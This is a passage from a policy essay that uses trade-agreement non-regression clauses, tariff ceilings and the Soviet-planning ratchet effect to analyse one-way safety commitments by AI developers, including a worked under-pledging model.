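American and Guatemalan unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala did not enforce its labour laws. The United States asked for a panel in 2011, then suspended the case to negotiate an enforcement plan, which the two governments signed in April 2013. Guatemala failed to carry out key parts of it, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*, and the case resumed in September 2014. The panel ruled in June 2017, nine years after the unions complained.

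The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *Guatemala* (2017) found that the Guatemalan government had failed to make employers obey court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers. Most of the orders required employers to reinstate workers they had dismissed for union activity. The United States then had to prove that these failures formed a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and occurred "in a manner affecting trade".

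Guatemala argued that an effect on trade meant a change in prices or in the amount traded. The panel disagreed, because an employer may keep its savings as profit, and exchange rates or material costs can hide a change in price. Employers also hold most of the relevant figures, and the panel had no power to demand them. The United States argued that any saving in an exporter's labour costs was enough. The panel rejected this too, because that test would cover almost every failure in an exporting industry and make the words about trade redundant. It asked instead whether the failure had given an employer engaged in trade "some competitive advantage", and did not require an exact figure for that advantage.

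| Employer | What the United States proved | Competitive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Four port companies | Officials did not enforce orders to reinstate groups of dismissed workers | Not proved; no evidence that exporters paid less for loading |
| Avandia (clothing) | Seven of nine dismissed union leaders were still out of their jobs nine months after a court order | Yes |
| Fribo (clothing) | Fifteen workers returned after about three months, seven of them without back pay | Not proved; no evidence of harm to the union |
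| Alianza (clothing) | One worker remained without a remedy | Not proved; too little evidence of a wider effect |
| Solesa (rubber) | Two workers remained without a remedy | Not proved; no evidence that Solesa exported to the other parties |

Avandia had dismissed the entire provisional committee of a new union in November 2006, just as the union tried to open negotiations. The panel did not need the company's accounts to conclude that this had removed the risk of collective bargaining for a substantial period. But a failure involving one company could not amount to a recurring course of action or inaction. The panel assumed for the sake of argument that the eight failures together did, but the claim failed because it had found an effect on trade in only one of them.

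Critics called the test unworkable. That is fair for the port companies, where the United States would have had to trace savings from a loading company through a state-linked port authority to an exporter. It is less fair for the clothing factories, because the panel said that first-hand evidence from union organisers about the effects of the dismissals could have helped, and the United States had submitted none. A better-prepared case might have won, but the result still depended on how much the employers had gained over their competitors, not on the harm to the dismissed workers.

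### How the USMCA shifted the burden

The panel had observed that governments could have used clearer language if they wanted to cover every repeated failure in a traded sector. *Fit for Purpose* (2021), by Kevin Banks, who had chaired the panel, explains that the USMCA's negotiators did so after the ruling by agreeing on a definition of the disputed phrase. Under the new definition, a failure to enforce affects trade if it involves a person or industry that produces traded goods or services, or that competes with imports from another party.

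The agreement also reverses the burden of proof by requiring panels to presume that a failure to enforce affects trade or investment unless the accused government shows otherwise. As under the French rule, the burden falls on the government that can more easily obtain the evidence. Under the USMCA's rules, all three Guatemalan clothing companies would have met the trade requirement, since each exported goods worth millions of dollars to the United States. The United States would still have had to show a recurring course, but its case would probably have been much stronger.

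The USMCA also created a rapid response mechanism for complaints that a particular worksite denies its workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. The complaining government doesn't have to show a pattern across the country. If independent experts confirm the problem, that government can put tariffs or other penalties on the worksite's goods, and in some cases block them. Strictly speaking, the mechanism enforces a minimum standard rather than a non-regression rule, because a factory that has never allowed a genuine union can breach it without getting worse.

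### Korea and a duty without a trade test

The EU won a labour case against South Korea in January 2021 without proving any effect on trade. As IISD's *The "trade-related" conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel* (2021) describes, the two had committed in Article 13.4.3 of their trade agreement to "respecting, promoting and realising" basic labour rights, in line with their duties as members of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Korea argued that this chapter of the agreement covered only trade-related aspects of labour. The panel of experts found that the commitment came from ILO membership and applied whether or not a breach affected trade.

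The panel ruled against Korea on freedom of association, and Korea had to bring its law into line. Korea had also promised to work towards ratifying the ILO's fundamental conventions, and there the panel accepted that it had made "continued and sustained efforts", according to Steptoe's *The EU-Korea FTA Labor Dispute*.

In the Korean case, the EU relied on a promise that measures a country against an international standard rather than its own past. The ruling therefore does not show that another panel would drop the trade requirement from a non-regression clause. The EU–UK clauses, like the one in CAFTA-DR, also expressly mention trade. A drafter who wants to protect workers for their own sake should leave out the mention of trade, though competitors may then be less interested in signing.

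### Rebalancing instead of prohibition

Non-regression clauses do not help a country that raises its standards while its competitor's stay the same. Article 411 of the EU–UK agreement deals with this by allowing "rebalancing measures" when large differences in labour, environmental or climate protection, or in subsidies, have "material impacts" on trade or investment. A side can take these measures even if neither has broken a promise. The article's text, reprinted in *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* (2020), begins by recognising each side's right to set its own policies.

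Suppose the EU tightens a rule, adding €5 to the cost of making a €100 product, while Britain keeps its rule unchanged. If British exporters gain a material advantage, the EU might impose a tariff of up to about €5 on the British product. Britain could still keep its rule, but its exporters would lose the advantage. In the earlier two-country example, the tariff would raise the score of the country with higher standards from 1 back towards 3, so that country would risk less by moving first.

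The EU would have to notify Britain and hold consultations. It could act five days after these ended, unless Britain asked for an arbitration tribunal, which has 30 days to rule. The measure must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the EU would need "reliable evidence" of the impact, so it might face some of the difficulties the United States had with Guatemala. If a measure lasts a year, or the two sides use such measures often, either can request a review, after which one of them may terminate the trade part of the agreement. Rebalancing is therefore a risky response to a small difference.

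Neither side appears to have used rebalancing so far. In November 2026, after the agreement's first five-yearly review, the two sides' leaders affirmed that the agreement "functions effectively" despite some remaining barriers, according to the Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026). They are moving to a different arrangement for food and for plant and animal health. The European Commission's draft *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* would have Britain follow EU rules as they change, which lawyers call dynamic alignment. This prevents undercutting in those areas, but it is not a one-way rule, because Britain generally has to loosen a rule if the EU does.

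### Competitors as enforcers

Unlike a promisor acting alone, a competitor has a motive to watch for breaches. The United States Congress set aside $30 million over eight years to monitor labour conditions under the USMCA, and $180 million over four years to help Mexico carry out its labour reforms. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026) reports that the United States has brought about 40 rapid response cases over Mexican worksites. Many ended in an agreed remedy or during the first review, and only six involved a panel.

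But competitors enforce the promises that suit them, and the larger economy does most of the enforcing even though the promises are formally mutual. Mexico has never used the mechanism against an American worksite, and it would struggle to do so, because the worksite must already be under an enforced order from the American labour board. The United States and Canada have no such mechanism between them.

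A country can also bypass the agreement by acting under its own law. Under the USMCA, all three countries promised to ban imports made with forced labour. In June 2026 the United States found, under its own trade law, that Canada and Mexico had "failed to effectively enforce" their bans, and it imposed a 10 percent tariff. Both countries contest the finding and the tariff. In July, at the first joint review, the United States declined to renew the USMCA for another 16 years "in its current form", although Canada and Mexico wanted to. The agreement stays in force until 2036, with a review every year unless the three countries renew it. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reported that by November the United States was also charging 50 percent tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods.

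This weakens the incentive to keep a mutual promise. The threat of a penalty deters a country from cutting standards only if it can avoid the penalty by keeping its word. A government that expects tariffs whatever it does has less reason to bear the cost of high standards.

### Have the clauses changed what governments do?

The best evidence comes from Mexico. In Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (September 2026), the unions credited the rapid response mechanism with contributing to dozens of victories for workers who joined genuine unions and negotiated strong agreements. They also said that employers still routinely violate workers' rights, and that flawed investigations and slow panels have made the mechanism less effective. Some of the progress is due to American funding and to Mexico's 2019 labour reform, which followed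 years of domestic debate. The threat of a tariff on one factory's exports probably also helped, because it fell directly on the employer who could fix the problem.

Korea ratified three ILO conventions as a result of its dispute with the EU, according to *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute*. President Moon Jae-in had already promised ratification in the 2017 election campaign, so the dispute may have sped up a change that was coming anyway. The European Trade Union Confederation welcomed the ruling but blamed the agreement's lack of sanctions for a "decade long struggle" (*Korea trade breach shows need for EU sanctions over labour violations*). Guatemala, by contrast, signed a plan while a case was pending against it but did not carry out the plan.

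Protection rose in both Mexico and Korea, but there is much less evidence that a clause has stopped a government from lowering it. Britain's 2023 law on minimum service during strikes came close to a test. It let employers in services such as health, transport and education name staff who had to work during a strike. In October 2023 the EU said it doubted that the law complied with the non-regression clause, and Britain replied that the law had no impact on trade or investment. This was hard to rebut because few British hospitals or fire services compete with European ones. A Labour government has since repealed the law, but it had promised unions the repeal before it took office. As in France, there is no record of cuts that governments may have dropped because they feared a challenge.

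## Trade treaties that lock in market opening, and why states promise less than they do

Many trade agreements contain an automatic ratchet for foreign investment and services, so a government that voluntarily opens a market further may not close it again. Governments list exceptions for sectors where they want to stay free to add restrictions later. For tariffs on goods, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise only a maximum, and many set it far above what they charge. India's average maximum is about three times its average tariff. Economists explain such gaps as room to raise tariffs under future political pressure, and similar reasoning can show when a one-way rule would lead an AI developer to promise less.

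### How the ratchet works

NAFTA required each of its three members to treat investors and service companies from the other two at least as well as its own. All three had laws that broke this rule, such as caps on foreign ownership, and they listed the ones they wanted to keep in an annex. Trade lawyers call these laws non-conforming measures. According to the annex's introduction, in the International Trade Administration's *Reservations for Existing Measures and Liberalization Commitments* (2023), a government could also use an entry to commit to opening its market further, immediately or later.

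Article 1108(1)(c) protected an amendment to a listed law only if it did not make the law less conforming than it was immediately before. The CPTPP, a trade agreement that eleven Pacific countries signed in 2018, repeats the rule in Article 9.12 for investment and Article 10.7 for services. Law Insider's *Common use of Non-Conforming Measures Clause in Contracts* lists other free trade agreements with the same wording.

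Suppose a country lists a law that limits foreign ownership of its airlines to 49 percent. Its parliament later raises the limit to 60 percent, although no treaty requires it to. The law "immediately before" any new amendment is then the one with the 60 percent limit, so parliament can't lower the limit to 59 percent, let alone 49, even though 49 is still the figure in the annex.

This is a moving baseline, like the one Belgian judges use, but the clause has no test that would let a government justify going back. A government that wants to try a 60 percent limit for a couple of years therefore has a good reason not to. Vietnam negotiated a softer version for its first three years in the CPTPP. During that time it could reverse a voluntary opening as long as its rules did not become more restrictive than they were on the day the agreement took effect for Vietnam. It had to give the other members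 90 days' notice, and it could not take a benefit away from an investor who had already acted on it.

The *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)* had no such ratchet for tariffs. A footnote allowed a government that had cut a tariff ahead of schedule to raise it again to the agreed level.

NAFTA also let foreign investors bring claims against a government before arbitrators, so companies could enforce the ratchet themselves. Canada had listed a law on oil production off Newfoundland that required companies to spend money on research in the province. In 2004 the regulator issued guidelines under that law that set minimum spending amounts. Two oil companies, Mobil and Murphy, brought a claim, and in 2012 a majority of the tribunal ruled for them. Canada had not amended the listed law, but the majority found that the guidelines demanded considerably more than the earlier arrangements and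 so fell outside the listing.

### The second list

A government can avoid the ratchet by putting a sector on a second list. For sectors on NAFTA's second list, a member could keep its existing restrictions or "adopt new or more restrictive" ones, according to Global Affairs Canada's *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)*. If airlines were on this list, the country in the example could lower its ownership limit from 60 percent to 49, or to zero.

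The entries on the first list refer to particular laws, while those on the second can cover a whole field of policy, including future laws. Canada, Mexico and the United States all used the second list for social services such as health care and public education. They could then open part of a health system to foreign companies and later return it to public control without breaching these rules.

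Negotiators have good reason to write such entries broadly, because the rules in this type of agreement apply to everything a government hasn't listed. If an official forgets a sector, the government gives up its freedom there for good, whereas listing too much only means having to defend the entry against the other side's objections. Officials will probably be most cautious about sectors whose future is hard to predict, so the ratchet tends to cover the sectors where governments least expected to change policy.

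The same could happen with a ratchet for AI safety. If every safeguard a developer adopts becomes compulsory, the developer could label new safeguards as trials outside its framework. A regulator would then have to decide which trials count.

### How far promises lag behind practice

When a country joins the WTO, it agrees to a maximum tariff, or bound rate, for most or all products. It can raise this ceiling only by negotiating with its main suppliers, who may raise their own tariffs if they are not compensated. It can charge less than the ceiling at any time, and the lower tariff does not become the new ceiling. The gap between the ceiling and the tariff actually charged is called the binding overhang. The table uses averages from the WTO's *World Tariff Profiles 2025* (2025), which gives the ordinary tariffs that members applied in 2024 to countries without a special deal.

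| WTO member | Average ceiling | Average tariff applied | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50.8% | 16.2% | 34.6 |
| Indonesia | 37.1% | 8.0% | 29.1 |
| Mexico | 36.2% | 7.4% | 28.8 |
| Brazil | 31.4% | 12.0% | 19.4 |
| China | 10.0% | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| European Union | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| United States | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.1 |

India's gap is approximate because India has ceilings for only about 74 percent of product categories, so the two averages cover different goods. This mismatch is worse for some countries not in the table. Nigeria's ceilings average 120.5 percent, ten times its average applied tariff, but cover only a fifth of its products.

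India lowered its average applied tariff from 18.1 percent in 2022 (WTO, *India* profile) to 16.2 percent in 2024, while its average ceiling stayed at 50.8 percent. The United States has long complained about this gap. According to PTI (2026), the US trade representative objected in a 2026 report on trade barriers that India has considerable freedom to change its rates. The previous year, the US complained that this freedom causes "tremendous uncertainty" for exporters, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India has highest applied MFN tariffs, lacks transparency*. India replies that its tariffs comply with WTO rules. Both are right, because the rules allow India to change its rates as long as they stay below the ceiling.

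Services show the same pattern. In *Services Trade Restrictiveness Index (STRI)*, written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Benz and Rozensteine (2021) scored actual restrictions in 45 countries and 21 sectors on a scale from 0 to 1. They also scored the most restrictive rules each country could adopt without breaking its WTO commitments on services. A country with no commitment in a sector could in theory shut foreigners out completely, so it received the maximum score for the restrictions a commitment could have covered.

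They found that countries' actual rules are much more open than their promises. The gap is widest in Costa Rica, Colombia and Chile, which are fairly open in practice but made no promises in many sectors. It is narrowest in Russia, partly because Russia already has so many restrictions that it could add few more. A small gap can therefore mean either that a country promised a lot or that it is restrictive. Judging AI developers only by how closely their practice matches their promises would be misleading for the same reason, because a developer that promises little and does little would score well.

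Governments promise more in regional agreements, where they choose their partners, than in the WTO. On average, the 18 regional agreements in the OECD study removed 40 to 70 percent of the gap between what governments promise and what they do. One of them was the CPTPP, which contains the ratchet, so governments can promise something close to what they do even with a ratchet. But they also get more in return from a regional partner than from the WTO's whole membership, and they can exempt awkward sectors through the second list. The comparison cannot separate these effects.

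### Why a ceiling above current policy can make sense

Economists have explained why trading partners might agree to let a country keep its tariff ceiling above the tariff it charges. The partners would seem to have reason to object to the gap. They could simply ask the country to lower its ceiling to its current tariff, which would not require it to cut the tariff today.

Amador and Bagwell (2010), in *On the Optimality of Tariff Caps*, consider governments that sign a trade agreement before they know how hard their industries will press them for protection. Each government later learns how strong this pressure is, but its partners can't observe it. A treaty that allowed higher tariffs only under exceptional pressure would not work, because every government would claim to be under such pressure. A tariff cap avoids this problem because governments can set any tariff up to the cap without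 proving they are under pressure. Amador and Bagwell's later paper, *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps* (2013), sets out the conditions under which a cap is the best available agreement. When an AI developer loosens a commitment, outsiders likewise can't observe how much pressure it was under.

Beshkar, Bond and Rho (2015), in *Tariff binding and overhang*, use this approach to explain why some countries have much more room than others. In their model, the tariff a government would choose on its own is

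t = (θ + ωη) / (η − θ)

Here θ is the extra weight the government gives to the protected industry's profits, and θ rises when the industry lobbies harder. η is the cost of protection to the country's own economy. ω is the importer's market power, since only a large importer can force a foreign seller to lower its price by taxing the product. Setting ω to zero in the same formula gives the tariff that is best for both countries together, because the foreign seller loses whatever the importer gains from pushing down the price.

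The next table applies the formula to hypothetical numbers. It sets η at 2, and θ at 0.1 in a quiet year and 0.3 in a year of heavy lobbying. It sets ω at 0.01 for the small importer and 0.1 for the large one.

| Tariff | Quiet year | Year of heavy lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both countries together | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| Small importer's own choice | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Large importer's own choice | 15.8% | 29.4% |

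A ceiling of 17.6 percent suits the small importer. In quiet years it charges 6.3 percent, close to the best joint tariff, which leaves an overhang of 11.3 points. When lobbying is heavy, it can raise its tariff to the ceiling. But under the same ceiling, the large importer would charge 15.8 percent in quiet years, which is far too high. If both kinds of year are equally common, its partners would do better with a ceiling about halfway between 5.3 and 17.6 percent, or roughly 11.5 percent. The large importer would then charge the full 11.5 percent every year and have no overhang.

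The evidence broadly fits this explanation. Just after the WTO began in 1995, members charged less than their tariff ceiling on 69 percent of more than 92,000 tariff lines. The United States, the European Union and Japan were at the ceiling on nearly everything, while 17 percent of countries were not at the ceiling on any product. Beshkar and colleagues also found that ceilings tend to be lower where a country has more market power. Raising a country's share of world imports in a sector from the median to the 75th percentile lowers its ceiling by about 15 percent. Politically unstable countries have higher ceilings, as expected if they need more room to raise tariffs.

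Other motives probably contribute. A negotiator may keep a high ceiling to trade away later. *Domestic political competition and binding overhang in developing countries* (Lake and Linask, 2015) argues that exporters and import-competing industries take turns pressing the government as the economy changes, so tariffs move up and down beneath the ceiling. Still, in the main account, a government can in good faith promise less than it does, with its partners' agreement. A low promise is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer intends to behave badly.

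### When governments use the room

Mexico recently used a good deal of its overhang. From 1 January 2026 it raised tariffs on 1,463 product lines, including 316 that had been duty-free, according to White & Case's *Mexico formalizes and expands import tariffs*. The increases run up to 50 percent. The new law made permanent some increases that the government had decreed in 2023 and 2024 as temporary, urgent measures. Countries with a trade agreement with Mexico keep their lower rates, but India has none, as PwC India warned exporters in *Mexico government announces increase in import tariffs on certain products* (2026). A further decree, covering 185 lines, complies with WTO tariff rules as long as the new rates stay within Mexico's ceilings, according to White & Case's *Mexico issues new presidential decree imposing tariffs on 185 tariff lines*.

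An automatic ratchet would have prohibited these increases. But Mexico might never have abolished the tariffs on those 316 lines if it had known it could not bring them back.

Escape clauses offer another kind of flexibility. WTO members may temporarily exceed their ceilings when, for example, a surge of imports seriously injures an industry or foreign firms sell below a fair price. They must first investigate and show that the conditions hold. Beshkar and Bond (2017) analyse both kinds of flexibility in a single model. Kuenzel (2019) points out that a country already at its ceiling has no lawful way to protect an industry on its own initiative except through an escape clause. He cites an estimate that the share of products under such temporary protection worldwide rose from 0.5 percent in 1990 to 2.5 percent in 2015.

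An escape clause and a tariff ceiling set above the current rate can partly substitute for each other. A government that trusts the escape clause can accept a ceiling close to its current tariff, while one that doubts it could meet the clause's conditions will want a higher ceiling. If the same is true of AI developers, a one-way rule with a workable escape clause can secure more ambitious promises, but a clause that is too easy to use would allow the unjustified loosening the rule is meant to prevent.

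### What a loose ceiling is worth

The economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão have shown that a ceiling far above current tariffs can still encourage companies to export. A company that wants to export has to pay for market research, dealers and changes to its product before it earns anything, and it can't recover this money if tariffs later shut it out. The ceiling rules out the largest tariff increases, and some companies will enter the market only if that risk is gone.

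Suppose a country charges a tariff of 7 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that a trade war will lead it to want a tariff of 60 percent. Without a ceiling, the expected tariff is 12.3 percent. With a ceiling of 36 percent, it falls to 9.9 percent, even though the ceiling is about five times the current tariff. The benefit is larger for a company that could survive a tariff of 36 percent but would go out of business at 60 percent.

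A commitment to open markets is worth more when it is close to a country's actual rules. An OECD report on services cites two studies which found that countries trade more when the gap between their WTO commitments and their actual rules is smaller. Echandi and Magdeleine, in *Trade and Development Chart*, expect that narrowing this gap, which is particularly wide in developing countries, would attract foreign investment. There is a real risk that countries will reverse market opening, since new restrictions on services outweighed new openings across 51 countries in 2025, according to the OECD (2026).

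All this assumes that governments respect their ceilings. The United States has the lowest average ceiling in the first table, at 3.4 percent. Digital Policy Alert's *US import tariffs* (2026) puts the average US tariff on 24 July 2026 at 11.2 percent, while Business Today's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4% On Latest Tariffs* (2026) gives a lower estimate by the rating agency Fitch. These tariff averages are weighted by how much of each product the country imports and the average ceiling is not, so they are not strictly comparable with it. But the latest duties bring the combined tariff on many goods to 10 percent for imports from the European Union and 12.5 percent for those from Japan, well above the usual American ceiling. An exporter would probably have been safer with a higher ceiling that the government respected.

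### A worked example of under-pledging

This hypothetical example applies the same reasoning to an AI developer. Safety measures range in strictness from 0 to 10, and the right level today is 8. Next year, researchers will find that the right level is either 10 or 4, with equal probability. The loss is the square of the error, so a developer that is 2 points off loses 4. The developer wants to minimize its total loss over the two years, and it always does exactly what it has pledged.

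A developer that may revise its pledge freely pledges 8 now and moves to 10 or 4 next year. It loses nothing.

Now suppose that the pledge, c, can only rise. This year the developer loses (c − 8)². If the right level turns out to be 10, it raises its pledge to 10 and loses nothing more. If the right level turns out to be 4, it is stuck at c and loses (c − 4)². The second case has a probability of one half, so the developer minimises

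(c − 8)² + ½(c − 4)²

The slope of this expression is 2(c − 8) + (c − 4), which is zero when 3c = 20, so the best first pledge is 6.67, with an expected loss of 5.33. A pledge of 8 would be right today, but its expected loss over both years is 8. The developer under-pledges by 1.33 points even though it only wants to get the level right. Karnofsky described the same response when he remarked that Anthropic would have designed a far less ambitious policy, and the low climate pledges of some large emitters may be another example.

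So far the one-way rule only does harm, because the developer never loosens its pledge without good reason. Now add a chance q that commercial pressure takes over next year and cuts strictness to 2, or to the floor if there is one. Without a rule, the developer is then 8 points too low if the right level is 10, and 2 points too low if it is 4. The average of 64 and 4 is 34, so the expected loss is 34q. Under the one-way rule, last year's pledge is the floor, and the expected loss is

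(c − 8)² + ½(c − 4)² + ½q(10 − c)²

The last term covers the case where the developer should have moved up to 10 but pressure keeps it at the floor. Pressure makes no difference when the right level is 4, because the developer is stuck at c anyway.

| Chance of commercial pressure, q | Expected loss with free revision | Best first pledge under the one-way rule | Expected loss under the one-way rule |
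|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 6.77 | 5.87 |
| 18.5% | 6.3 | 6.86 | 6.3 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 6.97 | 6.85 |

The one-way rule does better once q passes about 18.5 percent. The best first pledge also rises slightly with q, because a higher floor protects better against pressure, but the pledge stays well below 8.

### Which assumptions matter

The 18.5 percent figure depends on numbers chosen for illustration, and some of them affect it a great deal. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

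| Change to the example | Best first pledge if q = 0 | One-way rule does better once q passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.67 | 18.5% |
| Pressure cuts strictness only to 4 | 6.67 | 41% |
| The chance that the right level falls to 4 is one in four | 7.2 | 7% |
| Being too lax costs twice as much as being too strict | 7.2 | 11% |
| A test allows half of the justified loosenings and no others | 7.2 | 11% |
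| Next year counts five times as much as this year | 5.14 | 10% |

The size of the cut under pressure has the largest effect. People who expect developers to abandon most of their safeguards will favour the rule even if they think this is unlikely, while those who expect modest trimming will want strong evidence that it is common. The chance that today's safeguards will prove excessive matters nearly as much. If the right level of safeguards could never fall, the developer would have no reason to pledge less than it does, and the rule would help at any value of q above zero.

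The last row shows a less intuitive result: when the future counts for more, the developer pledges less, because it may be stuck with a mistake for longer. Yet the rule becomes worthwhile at a lower value of q, because the damage from pressure also lasts longer.

The test in the fifth row turns the rule into a justified-regression rule. Even a test that wrongly blocks half of the sound corrections raises the first pledge and makes the rule easier to defend, but only if it also blocks every unjustified loosening, which no real test would do.

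The example also assumes that the developer bears the whole loss from its mistakes. A company that pays for its safeguards but not for most of the harm from a disaster would pledge less under any rule.

The most important assumption is that the developer does exactly what it has pledged. WTO members don't, and a developer under an ordinary non-regression rule wouldn't have to. It could pledge 4 and operate at 8. Without commercial pressure, it would then lose nothing, because it could still move to either 10 or 4 the next year. With pressure, the floor of 4 would reduce the expected loss from 34q to 18q. If q is 20 percent, the expected loss is 6.8 with free revision and 6.4 when practice has to match a pledge that can only rise. If the developer only has to stay at or above its pledge, the expected loss is 3.6 with a floor of 4 and 3.0 with a floor of 5, the best choice in this case.

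An automatic ratchet would remove this option, because operating at 8 would make 8 the new floor. The developer would then have to hold its actual safeguards down to about 6.7, much as factory managers and workers hold back output because a good year would raise their targets. But the loose floor works this well only if the developer voluntarily operates at 8 in ordinary times, and outsiders cannot require that when the developer has pledged only 4.

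## Planned economies and piece-rate work: why people hold back when targets only rise

Soviet factory managers had good reason to produce less than they could, because planners raised the next target after a good year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A manager who holds back for this reason reduces actual output, whereas a government that pledges less than it could may still do far more than it promised.

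### Soviet plans and piece rates

Soviet planners based an enterprise's target on how far it had fulfilled the previous plan, a practice called "planning from the achieved level". Managers earned large bonuses for meeting targets. According to the encyclopedia entry *Enterprise, Soviet*, they protected those bonuses by under-reporting what their factories could make and ordering more materials than they needed. In his 1962 reform plan, which appears in Michigan State University's *Liberman Proposal*, the economist Evsei Liberman argued that only an enterprise can discover its own reserves, and that it can do so only if it does not have to fear that good work will put it in difficulty the following year.

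Economists disagree about how much managers held back. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues re-examine the conventional view that managers produced below capacity. In their model, a manager also gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target, which gives anyone just short of it a strong reason to work harder.

Capitalist firms had the same trouble with piece rates, which pay workers for each item they make. Firms tend to cut the rate once workers earn too much, and workers respond by restricting output and keeping good ideas, such as quicker methods, to themselves, as Carmichael and MacLeod (2000) describe in *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect*. Workers at the clothing company Levi's reportedly hid inventory so as not to look too productive. For AI safety, the hidden ideas are more worrying than the restricted output,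 because other developers could have copied them.

### How much of the bonus a manager keeps

In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), Weitzman modelled a manager who weighs a higher bonus now against harder targets later.

Let y be a year's output and q the target. The manager earns a bonus b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it. Each year, the planner moves the target by a fraction λ of the last surplus:

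next year's q = q + λ(y − q)

Suppose the manager makes one extra unit this year and then returns to the old output. This year's bonus rises by b. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs the manager λb. The year after that, the target is still higher by λ(1 − λ), because it has begun to drift back, and so on. At an interest rate r, all these later losses are worth

b[λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + …] = bλ/(r + λ)

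Subtracting them from b gives the net reward for the extra unit:

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b·r/(r + λ)

If r is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the net reward is one sixth of b. A unit that seems to earn the manager 60 roubles earns a net 10, so the manager stops once another unit would take more than 10 roubles' worth of effort. Even if the planner moves the target by only a tenth of the surplus, the manager loses half the reward.

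Without interest, the later losses would add up to exactly b, so the manager in effect pays back the whole bonus over time and gains only from getting the money early.

In this model the target comes down again after a weak year, but under an automatic ratchet it would stay up. If a manager who is just meeting the target makes one extra unit, the manager earns b that year and the target rises by one unit for good. A manager who then returns to the old output loses b every year, which at 10 percent interest is worth 10b today. The manager should therefore avoid any improvement that might not last.

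### Why a capable factory imitates an ordinary one

Weitzman's planner follows a fixed formula. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) considers a planner who makes no promise about next year. Only the factory knows how productive it is, so the planner sets each new target using whatever the factory's output has revealed.

In a simple example, a factory earns 1 rouble for each unit it makes above a quota. Making y units costs y²/200 roubles in an ordinary factory and y²/400 in a capable one. Profit is highest at 100 units for the ordinary factory and 200 for the capable one. The planner can't tell them apart and wants both to keep running, so it sets the quota at 50, where the ordinary factory just breaks even.

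| What the capable factory does in year one | Profit in year one | Quota in year two | Profit in year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 200 units | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Makes 100 units, like an ordinary factory | 25 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Makes 200 units after the planner has credibly promised to keep the quota | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If a capable factory makes 200 units, it shows the planner what it can do, and the planner raises the quota until the profit is gone. If it instead produces only as much as an ordinary factory, it loses 25 roubles in the first year but gains 50 in the second. The capable factory therefore makes half of what it could.

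The planner can respond by paying more at the start. In this example, with a first-year bonus of about 1.41 roubles instead of 1, a capable factory would lose as much by hiding its capacity as it would gain. But the planner then pays both ordinary and capable factories more per unit. Freixas and colleagues show that letting capable factories hide is sometimes better, particularly if they differ little from ordinary ones.

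*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) allows for every level of ability instead of just two, which makes honesty even harder to obtain. The same capable factory can now pass for one that is only slightly worse, whose best output is 190. This costs it 0.25 roubles in the first year, because a factory that narrowly misses its best output loses almost nothing, and gains it 5 roubles in the second year through a lower quota. Laffont and Tirole proved that, without a commitment about the second period, no first-period payment scheme gets every firm to reveal its true ability.

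Laffont and Tirole also found that the problem disappears if the regulator can commit itself in advance. Its best policy is then to offer the same terms in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. They doubt that regulators can usually do this, since one administration cannot bind the next. The French Parliament faced the same limit with its non-regression rule, though it wanted to stop later lawmakers from lowering a standard, whereas a regulator trying to avoid the ratchet effect has to stop its successors from raising one.

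### Evidence from the laboratory

In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems* (1999), Cooper, Kagel and colleagues had Chinese students and Chinese managers who had dealt with planners in their own jobs play a game between firms and planners. In some sessions they multiplied the payments by five. They described the game in terms of planners and managers in some sessions and left out that context in others.

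Players only gradually learned to make capable firms look like ordinary ones, and they never did so completely. Higher stakes led to significantly more strategic play at the start. The realistic description also increased strategic play among the managers, but made little difference to the students. People with experience seem to hold back more readily once they recognise the situation. AI developers employ lawyers and policy staff who would probably recognise it quickly.

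How much people hold back depends heavily on whether anyone else will reward good performance. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but the effect almost vanished with competition, whether the market favoured firms or workers. A worker who can change employers has a reason to be known as productive, because another firm will pay for it.

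An AI developer cannot easily take its record to a more generous regulator. It might still gain from showing how much safety it can deliver if business customers or insurers pay for that safety. If they don't, the developer's position is closer to that of the workers without competition.

### Evidence from North Carolina's schools

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from schoolteachers. Starting in the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina paid a bonus to the principal and all teachers of any school whose test scores beat a target. The target depended on the same pupils' scores the year before, so teaching a class unusually well made the next year's bonus harder to earn.

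But when pupils change schools, their past scores go with them. If a school ends at fifth grade, good fifth-grade results raise the target only for the middle school that receives the pupils, whereas a school that runs to eighth grade has to beat the higher target itself. If the ratchet effect is real, fifth-grade teachers should work harder in schools that end at fifth grade.

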